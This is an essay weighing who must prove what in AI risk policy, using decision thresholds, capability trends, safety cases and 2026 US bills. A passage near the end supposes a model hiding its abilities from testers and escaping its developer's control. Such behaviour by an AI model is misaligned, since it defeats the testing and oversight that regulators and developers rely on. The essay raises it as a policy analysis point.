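A commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the* objected that Cowen uses doubts about long-term effects to dismiss technical arguments about immediate ones. Engineers can predict that a certain reactor design might melt down without knowing the future of nuclear power. The distinction is fair, but nobody has tested a theory of superintelligence on a real superintelligence, as engineers have tested their theories on real reactors.

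Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had already built a formal model of timing, which estimates how much computing power transformative AI would need by comparing it with biological systems. According to Grilo and Holm, her best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, but she thought assumptions giving anything from 2% to 45% might be defensible. Critics can see from her model exactly which assumptions to attack, which is what Cowen wanted, but sceptics and enthusiasts remain about as far apart as before. In his message, Karnofsky points out that climate scientists also argue about parameters they can't estimate well, without discrediting the broad picture. However, climate scientists can test their models against past warming, and there is no comparable record for testing a model of when AGI will arrive.

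Cowen's demand for a model is reasonable as a burden of production, meaning that people who predict AGI or disaster should set out their reasons in a form that others can examine. The demand can't serve as a burden of persuasion, because the lack of an accepted model is weak evidence that a prediction is false. Few people had tried to build one by 2023, so there might well have been none even if the people worried about AI were right.

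### The evidence of 2026

By 2026 people had much more evidence about when AGI would arrive than the number of years researchers had tried and failed to build it. METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then reports the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. By its figures, that length was under four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview three years later. Growth this fast is more likely if AGI is near than if it is far off, so it has reduced the burden of proof on those who expect AGI soon.

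METR says "at least" because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so anyone who extends the trend goes beyond what METR can measure. Getting from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes seven more doublings. At one doubling every four months, roughly the pace that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2026, the trend would reach 2,000 hours in the middle of 2028. At one every seven months, the average from 2019 to 2025, it would get there in the spring of 2030. Even then, METR's tasks are mostly in software and have clear criteria for success, and completing half of them is far less than doing nearly all intellectual work. A sceptic can reasonably stress that gap. Saying that no trend lasts forever is less helpful, because it gives no reason to expect this one to end before 2030.

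Developers' reports on whether AI is speeding up AI research bear directly on Karnofsky's prediction, which was about automating science. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models for these ratings and has an interest in the answer. Even if AI did that 26% instantly, research in which tasks follow one another would go only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. OpenAI also said in September that it had an automated "research intern", but Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In July, Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents attempt the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

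Forecasts made in 2026 still span decades, partly because the definitions differ. In July the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for a more demanding kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, for systems that outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. On the stricter definitions, neither group thinks AGI by 2030 is likely, so anyone who says it is has to show what both groups have missed. But a median of 2032 leaves a substantial chance of an earlier arrival, and the Metaculus forecast is therefore also evidence that anyone who calls AGI by 2030 nearly impossible has to rebut.

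## Who must prove what before action is taken

A government deciding whether to restrict AI can't stay undecided for years, as a listener to the debate can, because companies keep building AI while it waits. How much evidence it needs before acting depends on how much harm would come from restricting AI unnecessarily and how much from failing to restrict it if it is dangerous. For example, someone eating a mushroom that has a 10% chance of being poisonous would be foolish to finish it.

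### The threshold for acting

Suppose a government is considering a precaution against a danger that may not exist. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real and C the cost of acting needlessly. Let L be the loss that acting avoids if the danger is real, after subtracting what the precaution costs. Acting gains L with probability *p* and wastes C with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile on average when

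*p*L > (1 − *p*)C

Adding *p*C to both sides gives *p*(C + L) > C, so the government should act when

*p* > C / (C + L)

If L is 99 times C, the threshold for acting is 1/100, or 1%. Even a minister who thinks the danger has only a 2% chance of being real should therefore act, because 2% is above the threshold.

The same formula explains why criminal courts require more proof than civil ones. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. In a dispute over money, a mistake is about equally bad either way, so the threshold is 50%.

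C includes the benefits forgone because of the precaution as well as its expense. If a pause in AI development delays a cancer treatment, C includes the deaths of patients who needed it in the meantime. Suppose such forgone benefits make C ten times as large. L stays the same, because people killed by AI could not have used the treatment anyway. The threshold then rises from 1% to 10/109, or about 9%.

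A precaution may also fail. If the danger is real and the precaution works with probability *q*, acting gains L with probability *q* and wastes C the rest of the time. The condition becomes

*p* > C / [*q*(C + L)]

The table keeps L at 99 and uses invented values for the rest.

| C | Chance that the precaution works | Act if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1% |
| 10 | 100% | 9% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
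| 10 | 20% | 46% |
| 10 | 5% | never |

We can roughly compare the harm of delaying AI with the harm of extinction by counting only lives. About 60 million people die each year. If we guess that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay means 6 million more deaths, while extinction would kill 8 billion people. A one-year pause is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300. A fifty-year pause would have to lower it by 3.75 points.

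In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for the growth that transformative AI might bring, which could approach 20–30% a year. If the planner is as averse to risk as they consider realistic, it would pay a great deal to reduce the danger, and might prefer not to build such AI at all if some danger remained. This result can reverse only if there is no upper limit to how good life becomes as people get richer, because enough growth could then make up for the chance of losing everything. So two people who agree on the probability of extinction can still disagree about whether to build AI because they value great wealth differently. The model assumes a single planner who acts for all of humanity, whereas a real government has to consider whether other countries would continue if it stopped.

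### Making developers show that AI is safe

In a May 2024 paper in Science, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and more than twenty others argued that developers of the most advanced AI should have to show that their plans keep the risks within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices already do. There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on developers. They know more about their systems than anyone else and stand to profit from them, while the people who would bear the worst losses had no say in the matter. And if the potential loss is enormous, even a small remaining probability of disaster justifies holding a system back.

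The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, sets a higher standard. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a broad consensus among scientists that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports the work. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction.

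OpenAI has accepted part of this burden. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for doing well at tasks. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies normally train a model unless somebody gives them a reason to stop, but a safety case requirement would make them give good reasons for continuing.

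A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI plans to check these documents. Another member of staff looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the training run.

The dissent report is a good idea, since people rarely find the flaws in their own arguments. The vetoes may add less than they seem to, because leaders who all rely on the same misleading document will tend to miss the same flaw. These leaders also all work for the company that wants to train the model, although the guidelines give auditors access to check the case. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As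 Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi, a writer worried about AI risk, considers the plan far better than present practice if OpenAI carries it out in full, but is not sure it would be enough.

A more general objection, pressed by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that strong versions of the precautionary principle can forbid everything. Under these versions, nobody should take a step that might cause disaster until someone has shown it to be safe. That rules out building superintelligence, because nobody can show that it is safe. But a ban can't be shown to be safe either, since it might leave people without a vaccine in the next great pandemic or hand the technology to whichever government ignores the ban. If the principle applies to every step, it forbids both the ban and the absence of one. People who feel that it gives clear advice are usually thinking about only one of the two dangers.

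Defenders of precaution can reply that extinction, unlike a pause, is irreversible. This difference favours temporary measures, but not a permanent ban of the kind that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. The deaths of patients during a pause are also irreversible. Comparing these losses requires estimating how likely they are and how large they are, so precaution has to rely on something like the threshold after all.

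Dario Amodei's case against a pause can be sorted this way. In November 2026 he wrote, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. The first reason is mainly a doubt about whether a pause would work, which lowers *q*. The second raises C, and the third lowers *p*. Casar replied, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." His reply stresses L but doesn't answer the point about other countries.

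### Whether anyone could certify a consensus

Russell's defence of the Statement works only if developers could one day meet its condition. They are far from meeting it now. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Evidence could change many of those opinions, but probably not Yampolskiy's. The Statement requires a broad consensus, not a unanimous one, so he could not block it alone. But it doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be or which scientists count, and estimates of the danger from different groups of experts vary by a factor of more than sixty. A panel of safety researchers might withhold its agreement for decades after a panel of company engineers had agreed.

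The Statement doesn't name anyone to certify the consensus. Governments could appoint a scientific panel, as they have for climate change. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, Amodei wants state agencies or licensed third parties to carry out mandatory tests. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027. A body run by the companies would have an obvious interest in certifying a consensus, and a panel of people who have spent years warning about AI might find it hard to certify one.

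These testers would certify that a model had passed particular tests, which is much easier than certifying that scientists agree about superintelligence. Engineers can agree that a given wing will hold even if they disagree about the future of aviation. But even narrow tests need a shared measure. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers should have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories can't easily compare their figures, that outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published, and that the proposal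 leaves open who would enforce the limits.

The Statement's second condition, public support, is easier to measure but easy to misreport. In the institute's poll, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Hardin quotes Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That 95% includes everyone who did not support unregulated development, even anyone who was undecided or wanted fast development under some rules.

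When experts are divided, requiring a consensus decides the outcome in advance against whichever side has to show it. AI is banned if developers need a consensus that it is safe, and unrestricted if governments need a consensus that it is dangerous before they can restrict it.

### Making the state justify its restrictions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, they argue that a state that limits people's freedom must give them reasons they can accept, whereas someone betting on a horse race need not explain the bet to anyone. A rule against releasing AI models openly, for example, would disadvantage people and companies who benefit from such models, and they can fairly ask what justifies it.

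Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a policy based on the probability of extinction from AI would rest on guesses. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how often small ones strike and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so close to zero that it didn't show on the graph.

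We can't use good track records to decide which forecasters to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first reports it exactly. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They disagree slightly about only one event in a hundred, so under a standard scoring rule their average scores differ by something like 0.01², or 0.0001. Each score also has a variance of about 0.1 due to luck, so the chance error in an average over *N* forecasts is √(0.1/*N*). For this to be much smaller than 0.0001, *N* has to be around a hundred million. Nobody has made that many forecasts, so no track record could show that a person's 1% should have been one in a million.

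This is a strong argument against treating any estimate of extinction as a measurement. It doesn't show that the true risk is low, and one of their reasons for thinking the estimates are inflated doesn't hold for policy. They say that scoring rules push an unsure forecaster towards the higher end of a range, because the rules reward reporting the mean when the median might be closer to what the forecaster believes. But the mean is the right figure to compare with the threshold. If a minister thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, the chance of disaster is the average of the two, about 1%.

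A reader of the essay pointed out another difficulty. If people were certain to divert any asteroid heading for Earth, the forecast risk would be almost zero, but that would be no reason to stop diverting asteroids. The *p* in the formula is therefore the probability of disaster if the government does *not* act, and someone who gives a low forecast because they expect strict regulation has given a reason to regulate.

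A government that ignores every probability estimate and leaves AI unrestricted is still making a choice, the same one it would make if it had calculated that the risk was below the threshold for action. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked whether uncertainty was a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, which is also a claim about the probability of an event without precedent. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. Englander agreed, but asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

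Those who demand more evidence from advocates of restrictions argue that these advocates use high estimates of AI risk to justify limiting people's freedom, and that anyone who used low estimates for that purpose would owe the same justification. This is a reasonable principle about the use of state power, but it isn't evidence about AI. It also overlooks the risk that building a dangerous machine imposes on other people. If the state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, perhaps a company shouldn't expose everyone to a risk of death on the basis of such beliefs either.

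In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue more directly against restrictions. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and people to remain in control of it. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to absorb failures and recover from them, and they warn that limiting advanced AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Building resilience is good advice for most AI failures, but it helps least with one that nobody survives. Whether it is enough therefore depends on whether smaller failures would come first, which LeCun and Yampolskiy also disagree about.

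### Pascal's mugging

Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that expected-value reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. A closer comparison is Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Bostrom later wrote up as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay him with an enormous reward. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying. But however small the probability that he isn't, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

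The threshold formula has this weakness because C/(C + L) approaches zero as L grows. Suppose L is the 10⁵⁸ future minds in Bostrom's estimate and C is the lives of everyone on Earth, about 10¹⁰ people. The threshold is then roughly 1 in 10⁴⁸, so any greater chance of saving those minds would justify killing everyone alive. Almost nobody accepts that, so something in the reasoning must be wrong.

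Some philosophers limit how much any outcome can count, and others ignore probabilities below a certain size. A simpler reply is that when probabilities are this tiny, nobody can tell whether the argument supports an action or opposes it. A ban on AI that has one chance in 10⁴⁸ of saving the future may have a similar chance of dooming it, for example by leaving people unable to stop some natural disaster.

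None of this refutes ordinary worry about AI. A 5% chance of extinction isn't tiny, and neither is the superforecasters' 0.38%, since people insure their homes against less likely disasters. L is also large enough if we count only people now alive. The charge of mugging is fair against someone who concedes that the chance is one in a billion and still demands drastic action for the sake of unborn trillions, but not against someone who estimates 5%, although the critic may still doubt that estimate.

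Narayanan and Kapoor think that officials who believed in even a 1% risk of catastrophe would consider drastic policies such as stopping AI development. This overstates how much depends on the probability. In the earlier table, a precaution that costs 10 and works one time in five is justified only if the probability is at least 46%, so a 1% risk would not be enough.

### A burden that grows with the measure

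If the threshold depends on a measure's cost, different measures require different amounts of proof. The next table again uses invented numbers and keeps L at 99.

| Measure | C | Chance that it works | Act if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 0.01 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Long delay before release | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Ban | 20 | 50% | 34% |

The reporting duty almost never prevents a disaster, but it passes most easily because it costs so little. The formula also undervalues it, because the table leaves out the better evidence that reports give a government for deciding later whether it needs a ban.

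American proposals in 2026 varied in who would have to prove what. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senators also discussed letting the secretary ask developers for proof of reasonable precautions, which would put the burden of proof on developers. Reuters, in a report carried by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), couldn't determine what would count as reasonable.

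Anthropic's draft bill would automatically require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). To block a model, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

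Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticises these conditions as too narrow, and notes that AI companies might pay the evaluators who judge whether a risk exists. Fifty casualties is a low bar compared with extinction. The condition that the risk must be near-term is harder to meet. It works for dangers that can be detected in time, such as a model that testers catch helping to design a virus. But if a model could hide its abilities until it was too late to act, officials would not have the proof they needed. A burden of proof that rises with the severity of the measure therefore also has to account for how much warning the danger would give.

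Amodei's outline of 30 November seems to recognise this. According to InfoCom, it would let the authorities block training or use when a model's abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Officials would have to show that the model had passed a limit, which they can do with tests, but would no longer have to show that a catastrophe was close. The developer would bear the remaining burden of proof.

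Existing law requires much less. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow what they have published, and report serious incidents to the state. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In legal terms, SB 53 imposes a burden of production but not a burden of persuasion. Developers have to put their plans and incidents on record, but they can train and release their next model in California without convincing any official that it is safe.
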